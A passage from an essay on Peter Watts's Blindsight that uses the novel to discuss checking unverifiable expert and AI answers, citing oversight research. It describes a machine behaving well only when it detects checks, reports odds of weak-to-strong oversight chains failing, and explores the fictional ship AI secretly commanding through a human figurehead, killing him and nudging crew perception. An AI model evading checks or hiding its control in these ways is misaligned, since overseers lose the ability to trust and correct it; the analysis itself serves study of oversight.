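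Answers about Rorschach are harder to check than any of these. Mathematicians can write their questions down exactly, whereas Szpindel can't be more exact than "something like hostile". Some answers would still be easy to test. If a machine predicted where Rorschach would be in its orbit tomorrow, or how much radiation a tunnel would give off, the crew could check by measuring, however strange the machine's analysis was. But they have no calculation that would check whether Rorschach will attack, so they can only wait and see, and by then the answer is not much use to them.

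### What a good record is worth

If people can't verify an answer, they can at least ask how the same source has done before. There is a simple way to put a number on this. Suppose a source gets each answer wrong with probability *p*, and that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that *n* answers in a row are all right is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A source that is often wrong is unlikely to manage a long clean run. Statisticians therefore ask how large *p* could be before the run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

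*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Answers checked, all of them correct | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

A hundred checks that find no mistakes are therefore good evidence that a source is wrong no more than about 3% of the time, even if nobody understands its reasoning. One mistake among the hundred would raise that bound to about 4.7%.

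This is a real answer to Siri, but it works only if the answers being checked are independent of one another. In OpenAI's release, a single sign error invalidated three manuscripts because they all depended on the same calculation. Someone who had checked all three and found no errors would have had less evidence than three independent results would have given.

The checkers also have to pick their sample fairly. The results with Lean proofs may be the ones that were easiest to formalise, in which case their success would be weak evidence about the others. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. An honest record would include those and every failed attempt that the model presented as a success. One such case is public. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that experts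 had written as a test. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review." After experts reviewed the attempts, the company thought that at least five were probably right, but one it had been confident about was wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports.

The calculation doesn't apply to first contact, because it only covers questions of the kind in the sample. If Siri had written a thousand error-free reports on human specialists, the upper bound on the chance of an error in his next one would be 0.3%, but there would be no bound for a report about an alien. His skill may carry over, but concluding that it does requires an argument about how his method works and why it would still work on aliens, not just a count of past successes.

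Even if the bound carried over, it might not be low enough. An official deciding whether to fund the Kurzweil Institute would be very happy with a source that was wrong 3% of the time. But Theseus carries the fate of the world, as Siri puts it, and the crew will face the decision about Rorschach only once.

Checks can also mislead if the source can tell when they are coming. Suppose a machine is always right when it detects a coming check and wrong half the time when it doesn't. It will pass a hundred checks that it detects, and the calculation will give an upper bound of 3%, although its error rate on everything else is 50%. This doesn't require malice, since people also drive more carefully when a police car is behind them.

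The usual remedy is to check a random sample of the answers, chosen after the source has given them. If a machine slips 20 wrong answers into 1,000 and someone checks a random 100, the chance that all 20 escape is about 12%. A second round would make escape much less likely. But this only works if the checkers can check any answer that might be chosen, and nobody aboard Theseus can check the ones that matter most. A clever machine could also work out which question is the important one without any hint from the people asking, since Rorschach would be hard to mistake for a test.

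### Asking to see the working

When people can't check an answer and have no record to rely on, they can still ask its source for an explanation. Susan James already gives such explanations aboard Theseus, and if every specialist could do the same, nobody would need a synthesist.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train language models to write solutions to school-level mathematics problems that a weaker judge could check. They had noticed that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to follow. So they trained a small, weak model to judge whether solutions were correct, a stronger "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the weak one would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would fool it. Over several rounds, the weak model became harder to fool and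 the helpful model became more accurate. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful model's solutions, although only a machine had acted as judge during training.

But they got worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. The same method can train a model to be clear or to be convincing and wrong, and a reader can't tell from a solution's clarity which kind of model wrote it. The training also depended on problems with known answers, so that the weak model could learn whether it had judged correctly. The experiment is old by the field's standards, and OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that legibility hasn't kept up with ability. The company has promised clearer exposition in future releases.

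How much harder does supervision get as the gap between the two sides widens? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated it as a contest and rated the players on the Elo scale that chess uses. On that scale, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% against the weaker one. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to catch the other out, and fitted curves to the results. They then considered a chain in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which takes over as the overseer of the next. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated how often such a chain would succeed:

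| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. These estimates come from games and depend heavily on the game, so they aren't the odds for any real system. But they are evidence against the idea that a chain of supervisors, each slightly cleverer than the last, is bound to work all the way up. The people on Theseus seem to form such a chain, from Siri through the specialists to Sarasti. But each member would have to be able to check the next one up, and Szpindel thinks they wouldn't need vampires if they could do that.

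Even a clear explanation is useful only if it describes what led to the answer. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether these accounts were complete. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the option in the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did so in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may do better or worse, but the results show that an explanation can be fluent and relevant and still leave out what decided the answer.

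A reader of OpenAI's manuscripts gets less than this. The company published summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten of the results, and Leech and colleagues object to its calling these summaries reasoning traces, since they are compressed accounts of what the model tried. The missing reasoning hardly matters for a result with a Lean proof, because the theorem is true however the model found it. It matters when nobody can check an answer in any other way, because the account of the reasoning is then most of the evidence. Mission Control is in this position with Rorschach, and it gets its account from Siri, who admits that he doesn't know how he reads people.

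### Synthesists in writing about AI

A synthesist has much in common with a researcher who tries to work out what is happening inside an AI system and explain it to others. Few people who write about AI seem to have made the comparison. When *Blindsight* comes up in discussions of language models, it is usually because of Rorschach, which speaks good English but doesn't appear to understand it.

The comparison might make Siri's method look more reliable than it is. A researcher who thinks one part of a model is responsible for an answer can alter that part, run the model again and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong. Siri can only watch Szpindel's face and posture and see whether what Szpindel does next fits his interpretation. His rule against interfering with anything he studies also prevents him from running experiments that could show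 whether he is right.

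## Whether the observer can stay outside

Siri explains this rule to Amanda Bates, the crew's soldier. He says that Mission Control needs him because "nobody gets a good view of a system from the inside", and that his presence has nothing to do with trust. Bates suggests that his own view must be distorted too, and he replies that he is outside the system. When she points out that he is interacting with her now, he says that he is doing so only as an observer. He concedes that nobody can be perfectly detached but says it is possible to get close.

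A few moments earlier Siri had told Bates the opposite. She had asked why he was bothering with her when he could be simplifying Sarasti, the commander. He answered that every component of a system affects every other, so he couldn't make sense of Sarasti without taking her into account. If that is true of everyone who deals with Bates, Siri is part of the system too.

Siri could have claimed only that he has no theory of his own to protect. Szpindel, the biologist, has theories about Rorschach and would presumably like them to be right. That is a decent reason to have someone else report on Szpindel's work, and it would hold even if Siri influenced everybody he met. But using an outsider removes only this source of error, because an outsider still can't see most of the work he reports on.

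According to Siri, Bates hates what his presence implies, though she doesn't hate him. He says she thinks the people at home don't trust the specialists to speak for themselves, perhaps because the specialists are so far ahead of everyone else, and so have sent him to say what the specialists really mean. She tells him only that she doesn't need a translator. If the resentment is real, she has good grounds for it. Siri remarks that with the world at stake, people will want to keep an eye on an officer who made her name by dealing with the enemy. He doesn't say who would watch her, but he is Mission Control's only observer aboard.

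### Mission Control's informant

Szpindel jokingly calls Siri "commissar", and the name fits because Siri not only explains the specialists to Mission Control but also reports on how they are behaving. He has less power than a Soviet commissar, though, whose signature a commander at times needed on an order. Siri can only report, and nobody on Theseus needs his signature on anything.

Even so, a report can harm Bates. Siri encourages her to speak freely and reminds her that he is sworn to confidentiality. She thanks him, and he takes her to mean that nothing on the ship is confidential. She has a point, because although Siri may keep her remarks from the rest of the crew, he works for the authorities, who have already court-martialled her once.

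Szpindel tells Siri that he thinks Mission Control weakened the ship's defences for the sake of political appearances. He asks whether Siri is still writing "those postcards to posterity" and invites him to include the conversation in the next one, for all the good it will do. He is also speaking through Siri to the people he is criticising. Siri can't treat the remark as something he observed from outside the system, because Szpindel might have put it differently, or not made it at all, to someone who wasn't going to write it down.

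### Spying, and what it costs

Siri overhears a good deal. One night he is drifting towards the observation dome when he hears Szpindel and Michelle, one of the linguist's four personalities, talking quietly about the stars, and he stops to listen. The next time he plans it, hiding in an airlock until they have gone past, then waiting a few minutes before creeping up to the darkened bridge. He questions Bates openly only because she has nobody to confide in, which leaves him nothing to overhear.

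The synthesist would probably call his secret listening noninvasive, since people who don't know he is there can't adjust what they say. But he then has to protect the secret, which he does by misleading the ship's doctor.

Before anyone has entered Rorschach, Keeton glimpses something with arms squirming out of sight behind him while he is spying on the couple for the second time. After the first visit, he wakes in his pod, sees a grey, many-jointed limb hanging over the edge, and asks Szpindel to examine him. Szpindel blames Rorschach's magnetic fields, which can put neurons into an odd state that takes a week or two to wear off.

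Siri was seeing things before he went in, which counts against this diagnosis. But if he says so, Szpindel will ask where he was at the time. So he mentions only a flicker he once noticed elsewhere on the ship, and suggests it was Bates's rubber ball. Szpindel asks whether it had jointed arms, and Siri answers, "God no."

The diagnosis may still be right, since the first scrambler the crew kill doesn't look much like Siri's visions. But Szpindel made it without the best evidence against it, and if something had been loose on the ship, Siri's lie would have helped hide it. Siri's job is to report Szpindel's findings faithfully, and he made one of them less reliable so that he would still appear not to interfere.

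### Reading minds

Siri also reports private thoughts as though they were events. Sarasti decides to burst the tent that seals the crew's entrance to Rorschach, to see how the structure responds to a puncture. Before it bursts, Siri describes almost minute by minute what the people watching are thinking. Bates regrets having urged caution, then worries about what might live inside, then wishes the mission were under military jurisdiction. Susan James wants Robert Cunningham, the new biologist, to put out his cigarette. Nobody says any of this. Siri also makes up a line for Sarasti, who "might have said" that he couldn't understand how meat like Bates had survived to adulthood.

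Keeton sometimes attaches a probability to his conclusions. He notices from the ship's records that someone opened James's medical file while Cunningham was in Sarasti's quarters, and he concludes that there is an 82% chance that Sarasti finds James too trusting. That figure would be meaningful if about 82 of every hundred judgements he made with the same confidence turned out to be right, but nobody aboard is tracking how many do.

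Some of Siri's readings turn out to be correct. When the crew first wake, he sees distrust of Bates in the corner of Szpindel's smile. Weeks later he tells Szpindel that he has a problem with her, and Szpindel starts to deny it, remembers who he is talking to and explains the problem. Inside Rorschach, Bates announces that she is dead. Siri realises at once that she means it literally, while Szpindel is still wondering whether her suit has a leak. Her later answers support Siri's reading, since she insists that she doesn't exist. So he has a real talent, but in each of these cases the other person went on to say something that could have proved him wrong.

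Siri's conversation with Bates about the robots shows how an observer can record his own remark as someone else's thought. He remarks that it must be hard for Sarasti to combine so much intellect with so much instinctive aggression, and to make sure that the right part wins. She says she thought synthesists weren't supposed to have opinions, and he replies, "That wasn't mine." As she leaves, she observes that Sarasti could perhaps spend a little more time with the troops. Siri suggests that he may be keeping away out of consideration, and she says she's sure that's it. Siri reads this as "Vampire doesn't trust himself." That reading is possible, but it is very close to what Siri had said to her a few minutes before, and he now records it as hers.

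He has a similar blind spot about logic. He once concluded that nobody should ever reveal their birthday, because people who know it may slight you by ignoring it or throw a party out of guilt. If you keep quiet, nobody can slight you, and anyone who takes the trouble to find out the date must sincerely like you. He draws up a table of the outcomes for Sascha, another of the linguist's personalities, who tells him she would have left him on the spot. He considers the table irrefutable, but he filled it in himself and gave no value to a party that might be only partly sincere.

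Siri partly knows this about himself. Back on Earth, he suggests to his friend Robert Paglino that empathy is mostly imagining how you would feel in the other person's place, and asks what happens if you don't know how you would feel. Paglino kindly answers that Siri gets the same result in a different way, by using a flowchart he has improvised. This may be true, but the flowchart needs information about feelings, and Siri has to get it from somewhere.

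Cunningham gives Siri more trouble than anyone. His expressionless face leaves Siri with less to go on, yet Siri detects that Cunningham dislikes him almost as soon as he thaws. Cunningham also raises an objection to Siri's whole method when he says that philosophers' zombies, which act like people but have no consciousness, would be pretty good at faking it. If so, an observer who relies on outward signs can't tell a person who feels something from a thing that produces the same signs and feels nothing. Siri learned to get along with people by copying their behaviour, so he has particular reason to take this seriously. By the end of the book he does, and he is no longer sure whether he feels anything himself.

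### Sarasti takes over the witness

Siri's official detachment ends before the first visit to Rorschach. He reminds Sarasti that synthesists don't take part in field operations. Sarasti replies that Siri is a synthesist on Earth and in the Kuiper Belt, the region beyond Neptune where the ship was originally going, but "here you're mass". Siri works out that three valuable people are going in, and that adding him as a fourth gives an enemy a one-in-four chance of aiming at somebody the mission can spare.

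From then on Keeton complains that his presence contaminates everything he observes. He makes no suggestions that might affect an important decision, does as he is told and tries to behave like one of Bates's drones, and he thinks he mostly succeeds. But an extra person matters in a place where anyone may start hallucinating, and the crew couldn't have done the same work if he had stayed on the ship.

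Much later, when the crew have two captive scramblers, Sarasti attacks him without warning and badly injures his hand. Siri is terrified. He gets an explanation some time afterwards, in the conversation in which Sarasti shows him data in the form of screaming faces. (Whether the plan was Sarasti's or the Captain's is another matter.)

Sarasti tells Siri that people explain away unwelcome truths when the evidence reaches them a little at a time. He considers Siri worse than most, because Siri turns whatever he doesn't understand into mathematics and never has to take it in. This did no harm while Siri's job was only to transmit. Now Siri will have to convince people on Earth of what the crew have learned, and Sarasti thinks he can't do that unless he believes it himself. So Sarasti attacked him to break down his defences all at once, before he had time to rebuild them. Siri protests that he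 would have seen it coming if Sarasti hadn't forced him to take part in the mission. Sarasti more or less agrees, since sending Siri into Rorschach had spoiled his view as well as providing a decoy.

Then Sarasti tells Siri a vampire folk tale about a laser sent to find the darkness in a room with no windows and no other light. Wherever the laser points, it finds brightness, so it concludes that there is no darkness. Siri asks what on earth he is talking about, and Sarasti replies that Bates is not planning a mutiny.

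Siri has become convinced that Bates doubts Sarasti's leadership. Sarasti tells him, "Half of us is you." He explains that a synthesist isn't allowed opinions, so whenever Siri has one, he assumes it belongs to somebody else. Siri has these doubts himself and sees them in Bates. He thinks the crew despise him, so he sees contempt wherever he looks.

This fits a good deal of what Siri has told the reader, including the remark about Sarasti's instincts that Siri assured Bates wasn't his own. It also makes Cunningham's dislike of Siri less certain. But Sarasti would have a reason to deny that Bates wants to remove him even if it were true. He does tell Siri to ask her, but when Bates's earlier answers didn't match what Siri thought he saw in her, he believed what he saw.

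Network Ecologies' *On Peter Watts’ Blindsight* takes the novel as an illustration of how ambiguous anyone's place in a real network is. In Siri's case the ambiguity always works to Sarasti's advantage. Sarasti decides where Siri may stand and what risks he runs, and he releases information to the crew when it suits him. Siri's reports wait in the ship's transmission stack, which is his only way to send them. By the end Sarasti has turned the observer Mission Control sent to watch his crew into a messenger, deciding what Siri should feel about the scramblers and when he should leave to tell people about them.

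No single step looks like a takeover. Sending Siri into Rorschach was reasonable if the crew needed more people there, and Sarasti didn't cause the interference that delays the reports. But an observer who depends on the people he is observing for his safety, information and only way home has little independence to begin with.

### Whether the attack made him a better witness

Sarasti's plan has some merit. He concedes that a drone could carry the data home, but it couldn't answer people determined to explain the data away. And Siri was not a very good witness when he was detached, if half of what he saw in other people was his own projection.

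On the other hand, a man who believes something because his commander hurt him until he believed it has not thereby acquired any evidence for it. The value of a warning depends on two probabilities: how likely the witness is to give it if the danger is real, and how likely he is to give it if there is no danger. The rule is

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger).

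Suppose an official on Earth begins by thinking that danger and no danger are equally likely, and then receives a warning from Siri. With some invented figures:

| Siri's condition | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if there is none | Official's estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached, and inclined to explain things away | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Attacked, and now sees more clearly | 90% | 20% | 82% |
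| Attacked, and now simply convinced | 90% | 80% | 53% |

The attack makes Siri equally likely to raise the alarm about a real danger in both of the last two cases. His warning is worth much more than before if the attack has cleared his head, but almost nothing if it has only frightened him. He will sound just as sincere either way, so an official can't tell from his sincerity which has happened, and may well find him more persuasive than before in both cases. This weakens Sarasti's argument, because he considers whether Siri can convince people but assumes that what Siri convinces them of will be true.

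Sarasti might answer that he already knows it is true and only needs to get people to accept it. Even if he does know, Siri adds nothing as a witness, and Mission Control is relying on Sarasti, whom it can't question.

Siri probably still becomes a better witness, mainly because he stops leaving himself out. Looking back from the escape pod, he says he once threw away his own point of view but now sees that it matters. He tells the reader about the airlock, the lie to Szpindel, the mutiny that Bates wasn't planning and the attack. A reader who knows about these things can allow for them, whereas someone at Mission Control who received a tidy synopsis from an observer outside the system would have had no reason to try.

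So Siri's account is more trustworthy about himself and the crew than his official reports are likely to have been. But his conviction should count for very little in judging whether the scramblers are as dangerous as Sarasti believed, and an official would do better to look at the instrument records.

### Fourteen months for an answer

Soon after waking, Siri notices that the specialists would be essential wherever the ship had ended up, but that his own "usefulness degraded with distance". Sarasti's remark about mass makes the same point. In the Kuiper Belt, where the crew expected to wake, Mission Control could have read Siri's report, asked him a question and had a reply within a day.

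Near the start of the novel, Watts shows such an arrangement working when Mission Control picks an old robot probe near Neptune to track down a mysterious signal. The probe asks for clarification and waits between 14 and 17 hours for each reply. The delay doesn't matter because the source of the signal is a comet that stays where it is. Theseus would have to wait fourteen months, more than six hundred times as long, and Rorschach would change in the meantime.

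In the fourteen months it would take to get an answer from Mission Control, Rorschach orbits its dark planet more than 250 times. It grows by 8% during the crew's first five visits, one per orbit. At that pace it would be about five times its original size when the answer came, or about fifty times if the growth compounded. If Siri had managed to send a report on the day the crew first went in, and Mission Control had immediately ordered that nobody go in again, Szpindel would have been dead for more than a year when the order reached the ship.

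Earth therefore can't use Siri's reports to correct anything the crew are doing, but it could use them to prepare its defences or avoid the same mistakes with the next ship. The crew might also behave better if they expected to answer for their conduct later, as Bates has had to before.

### Who is left to hear it

When Sarasti sends Siri away, he tells him to survive and bear witness. Everyone who could contradict Siri or fill in what he missed dies with the ship, leaving him the only surviving source on the people he was supposed to observe from outside.

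On the way, he gathers from the radio and his father's message that the vampires have thrown off human control and may be wiping out ordinary people. If so, his report would be meant for the wrong audience. Sarasti hurt him to make him able to reach people who hide from frightening facts, but Earth's new rulers would be vampires, who don't need a synthesist to simplify things for them and presumably wouldn't care how he felt.

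In *Blindsight*, Siri never finds out whether anyone is listening to him. He thinks he could be the only conscious being left by the time he gets home, then recalls what Cunningham said about zombies and admits that he can't be sure even he is conscious. He tells his listener, if he has one, to imagine being Siri Keeton. In the sequel, *Echopraxia*, his father is listening, unless the transmissions are forged.

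## Who makes the decisions aboard Theseus

Siri never stops hating Sarasti for the attack, or feeling indebted to him for it. But the Captain, the AI that runs the ship, may have planned the attack and decided every other order Sarasti gave. Watts hints at this as soon as the crew wake up, but Siri doesn't get to ask the Captain about it until the ship is about to be destroyed.

### What the crew could see

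When the others come out of hibernation, Sarasti's pod is already empty. Bates guesses that he is communing with the Captain. Susan James says he could do that from there, and Szpindel replies that some things you do by yourself. So they all know that their commander talks to the ship's AI in private, which none of them can do. Siri compares the AI to God because it looks after everyone aboard but never answers when they call.

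The communications logs might have shown who ordered the ship to change course, but someone has locked them. The Captain may have made the decision while everyone slept, but Mission Control could easily have sent the order. Astronomers on Earth had found the dark body by the time Theseus turned, and the ship was only about fifteen times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, a distance a radio signal covers in about two hours. The ship gets its fuel with the help of a beam from the Icarus Array, an installation near the Sun. That beam followed the ship onto its new course, so somebody at home presumably knew where it was going.

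The launch of the first probe is better evidence. At the briefing, Sarasti tells the crew that a laser touched the ship four hours and forty-eight minutes earlier. He says that "we" sent back an identical signal and that a probe left half an hour before "we wake up". The crew have had about four hours to recover, so the probe must have left roughly twenty minutes after the laser arrived. Nobody on Earth could have ordered that, because a signal takes about seven months to travel between Earth and the ship. If Sarasti's "we" includes himself, he was asleep too, and the Captain answered an unknown power and launched a probe at it on its own authority. But he may have woken early and given the order himself. Szpindel wants to know why Sarasti is only telling them now, but doesn't ask who gave the order.

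During the approach the vampire Sarasti stays in his tent, "hardlined into the Captain", the ship's computer, and talks to the crew through ConSensus. Szpindel thinks some sparkles on the dark body are meteorites. Sarasti says they are the wrong colour, and they turn out to be machines four hundred metres long. Either Sarasti or the Captain could have noticed the colour, but the crew hear only from Sarasti.

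Later the main drive fires without warning. Even Bates, who is on the bridge, finds out only because the ship is already turning. The ship's factory has meanwhile started making radiation shielding. When someone asks whose orders these are, Sarasti appears overhead and says, "Mine." He then shows the crew the reason, a hidden object they will come to know as Rorschach. Siri says that neither Sarasti nor "the conjoined intelligence he shared with the Captain" could explain the movement of the surrounding rocks as the after-effect of some old disturbance. If so, the Captain had helped with the thinking behind Sarasti's order. But Siri is telling the story years later, after questioning the Captain, so "conjoined intelligence" may be hindsight.

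Siri mostly describes the division of labour the crew had been told to expect. Sarasti orders a landing on Rorschach, and the Captain finishes building the probe and steers the ship through the rocks. An outsider would have seen nothing to contradict the official account.

### Sarasti's death and the Captain's answer

In the final battle, Sarasti injects the drug that protects him from right angles and leads Siri towards the shuttle. The engine fires, and they start to fall down the corridor. Sarasti catches a rung with one hand and Siri with the other. A flat voice that Siri doesn't recognise announces that Susan James has barricaded herself in the bridge, shut down the automatic overrides and started an unauthorised burn. Siri realises that the Captain is addressing the whole ship, which he finds unusual. Sarasti shouts for an open channel to the bridge. Then he lets go of the rung and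 convulses.

Siri pushes Sarasti towards the infirmary, but one of the combat robots drives a spike into Sarasti's skull and begins cutting at its base. Siri accuses Bates, who says that the robot went rogue and that she could barely get it to self-destruct. Moments later Sarasti's corpse grabs Siri by the shoulder, and Bates orders Siri to go with it.

Sarasti's corpse now has an optical port in the back of its neck, where he used to plug in his cable. The Captain is moving the body and types its answers on a handpad, so Siri supposes the spike destroyed the parts of the brain needed for speech. When Siri asks why it killed Sarasti, the Captain replies, "Seizng. Cldnt cntrl."

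At the shuttle, Siri asks the Captain whether Sarasti ever decided anything on his own, or whether the crew was following the Captain all along. The Captain answers, "U dislke ordrs frm mchnes. Happier ths way."

The Captain tells Siri that the ship has a living commander because people resent taking orders from a machine and are happier if the orders seem to come from something alive. It doesn't answer any of his questions with a yes or a no. But this reason would be irrelevant if Sarasti had made every decision himself, so the Captain seems to be admitting that it made at least some of them. It doesn't say how many, or when it started. It is also trying to get Siri off the ship while scramblers break in, so it has a strong incentive to end the conversation quickly.

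"Happier" is a strange word for this crew. Michelle once asked what genius had decided to put a vampire in charge, and called it "hardly a big morale booster". Siri later remarks that they weren't very keen on taking orders from a vampire either. The planners could have chosen someone more pleasant to keep the crew happy, but the specialists would have become suspicious of an ordinary human who kept outthinking them. Everyone expects a vampire to reach conclusions nobody else can follow, so a vampire may have been the only commander who could pass on a machine's orders without seeming out of character.

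The answer about the killing is even less clear, because the Captain leaves out who couldn't control what. It could mean the Captain had always controlled Sarasti's body and lost that control when the seizure began. It could also mean the Captain needed a body just then and couldn't operate one that was convulsing. Or perhaps Sarasti had lost control of himself and was no use to anybody. Siri assumes in his question that the Captain killed Sarasti, and the Captain doesn't deny it.

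### If the Captain was in control throughout

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that an AI commands the ship. Popular summaries of *Blindsight* often make a stronger claim, that the ending reveals the AI had been controlling Sarasti all along. The AI could command the ship without controlling Sarasti if it told him what to do and he passed its orders on. The Captain's remark about orders from machines fits equally well whether Sarasti was relaying orders or being controlled.

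Network Ecologies comes close to treating Sarasti as a mouthpiece. It says that he seemed to be making decisions but turned out to be a conduit between the crew and the AI. It describes this in terms of networks, which consist of nodes and the links, or edges, between them. The crew deal with Sarasti and fear him as a node, but in the computer's calculations he is an edge that joins it to the crew. This describes his position well, but it doesn't show that he added nothing of his own. Siri also calls himself a conduit, but his readings of the crew turned out to be full of his own opinions.

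Some evidence suggests that Sarasti was a puppet. "Couldn't control" is most naturally something a controller would say, and Sarasti had a socket in his neck for the cable. The technology would also fit in 2082. Siri's mother lives in a virtual paradise called Heaven, which runs on its residents' spare brain capacity, and she tells him it takes some getting used to, "knowing your mind isn't quite yours any more". Siri also assumes that the right chemicals can override a person's refusal to cooperate.

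Just before he takes Siri to the shuttle, Sarasti makes an odd remark. He asks Siri to forgive him for leaving everything to him, and then says, "I don't know what I'm doing." This echoes Jesus on the cross, who asks God to forgive his killers because they don't know what they are doing. The remark may be only a grim joke by Watts, since Sarasti is a vampire about to have a seizure in front of some crosses, but it is literally true if the Captain is controlling him.

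It might also mean that Sarasti isn't fully conscious. In the same conversation, Siri wonders whether Sarasti is aware at all or only a mindless algorithm. But a lack of consciousness wouldn't settle who made the decisions, because the scramblers fight their own battles without being conscious, and an unconscious vampire could have made his own decisions too.

Other details don't fit a puppet very well:

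- Sarasti spends a good deal of time walking about with no cable in his neck. The Captain might have reached him through implants, but Siri never describes implants that can move a person's body.
- In the emergency, he shouts for an open channel straight after the Captain's announcement. If the Captain were controlling him, it would be shouting at itself, unless it was putting on a show for Siri.
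- Szpindel explains that geneticists could have cured the seizures, but that the cure would have ruined the pattern-matching that made vampires worth reviving. If the Captain did all the thinking, Sarasti didn't need that ability, and a commander who collapses at the sight of a window frame is a poor choice of puppet. (Szpindel calls this "the official story" and hints that he doesn't quite believe it. The seizures are also a convenient leash.)

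Watts gives a further reason to doubt that Sarasti was a puppet. He mentions in his notes to the novel that Sarasti sometimes clicked to himself when he was thinking, and a puppet would have no thinking to do. But Sarasti's corpse also clicks when it grabs Siri, and the Captain is running it by then, so the clicks are weak evidence of who was thinking before.

### If they decided together

Siri himself concludes that Sarasti and the Captain commanded jointly. Looking back from the escape pod, he calls them the real players and refers to "whatever hybridized intelligence those two formed". He has had about fourteen years to think about the Captain's answer, and he evidently doesn't take it as a confession that Sarasti was a puppet.

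The biology in Watts's notes helps explain what Sarasti and the Captain could each have gained from working together. Vampires like Sarasti have fewer long-range connections in their brains than humans do, so separate regions have to work alone and become extraordinarily good at finding patterns. The Captain might have wanted that ability as well as Sarasti's face. It has to guess at parts of Rorschach's magnetic field. Even together, the two can predict the paths of the enemy's machines only 25 hours ahead during the last battle, and they can rely on only half of that.

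But calling it joint command leaves open what happened when Sarasti and the Captain disagreed. Sarasti was a partner if he could refuse an order, but closer to a valued adviser if the Captain could always overrule him. An equal partnership is hard to believe in, because as soon as Sarasti stops functioning, the Captain kills him and uses his body. That happens in an emergency, though, so it doesn't prove that the Captain had overruled him before.

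Siri also suspects the ship of influencing the crew without giving orders. The captured scramblers tapped to each other in their cages, and he thinks Theseus heard them first and turned up the volume on Susan James's feed so that she would hear them and think the discovery was her own. He can even imagine, with some effort, that Theseus used its final approach to provoke Rorschach and see how it would fight. He has no proof of either. But if he is right about the tapping, even a complete record of who gave each order would miss some of the Captain's decisions, because James would have studied the scramblers' signals without being told to.

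### If the Captain only took over at the end

A sceptic could argue that Sarasti commanded the mission, as everyone had been told, until he collapsed. Siri witnesses the Captain controlling only a dead body. The Captain had to kill Sarasti and cut open the back of his neck first, which would be surprising if it had controlled him for years. It may have had no better way to give Siri instructions than through a corpse with a handpad, because ConSensus had failed and the Captain's voice on the public address system had cut out in the middle of a word.

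None of the critics quoted here takes this view, and the Captain's answer counts heavily against it. Siri asks about the whole voyage. "Happier this way" makes sense as an explanation of why a living commander had been giving the orders, but hardly anyone would be happier taking them from a corpse. The sceptic has to say that the Captain was lying or dodging the question. It may have been, but hinting that a machine had been in charge of him for the whole mission was an odd way to get a frightened man into a shuttle. The timing is also awkward for this view, because the robot killed Sarasti shortly before ConSensus went down.

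So Sarasti could have been the Captain's mouthpiece or its partner. The evidence fits either, and he may have been a partner on some questions and a mouthpiece on others. The Captain could still have controlled his every move, but the ending doesn't establish this, so it remains an interpretation.

### Who caused the seizure

Someone other than whoever had been giving the orders may have caused Sarasti's collapse. Siri notices a display in front of where Sarasti had been hanging, with six panels in two rows of three. The black borders between the panels form two large crosses. According to Watts's notes, a vampire has a seizure when the parts of his brain that handle vertical and horizontal lines fire together across a large enough part of his field of view. A big display at close range could cause this, but Siri has just watched Sarasti inject the drug that should have protected him, so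 Siri concludes that somebody tampered with the dose.

Nobody confirms this. Siri first suspects Bates, but he has already imagined one mutiny by her, and he also blames her for the killing, which the Captain later says it carried out itself.

A better suspect is the new personality that seems to have taken over Susan James. It seized the bridge at just the right moment, and Siri later decides that Rorschach had planted it in her head. But Bates thinks it was panicking, and it shouts that the ship is escaping although the burn has sent them towards Rorschach. Tampering with a drug takes planning, so this personality is a convincing poisoner only if Siri is right that Rorschach had planned everything.

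The Captain may have had the means, since it ran the ship's machinery and displays. But it had no obvious need to cause a seizure when a robot could kill Sarasti at any time, and if it was using him as a mouthpiece or a partner, it lost him in the middle of a battle. Rorschach was also hitting the ship with electrical discharges, although Siri doesn't see the lights fail until after the convulsions begin. The seizure could have been an accident if the fresh dose hadn't taken effect or wasn't strong enough for a display that size.

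The new personality seems most likely to have caused Sarasti's collapse, but the evidence is mostly motive and timing. Even a full confession would explain only the collapse, and Siri still wouldn't know whose orders Sarasti had been following.

### Why the crew couldn't tell

If Sarasti is in command, the crew hear the order he would choose on his own. If the Captain is in control, they hear the Captain's choice, and if the two decide together, they hear something worked out from both. When Sarasti and the Captain would choose the same thing, the crew get the same order in all three cases. That order is equally likely on every theory, so even a thousand like it wouldn't help the crew tell who is making the decisions.

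The crew could learn something from an order on which Sarasti and the Captain disagreed, but only if they knew what each would have chosen alone. They can't follow the reasoning of either, and they can't ask the Captain, which doesn't take their calls. In principle they could unplug Sarasti for a week to see whether his orders got worse, but somebody would have to tell him to give up his cable. When Michelle complains about having a vampire in charge, Szpindel asks whether she wants to be the one giving him orders.

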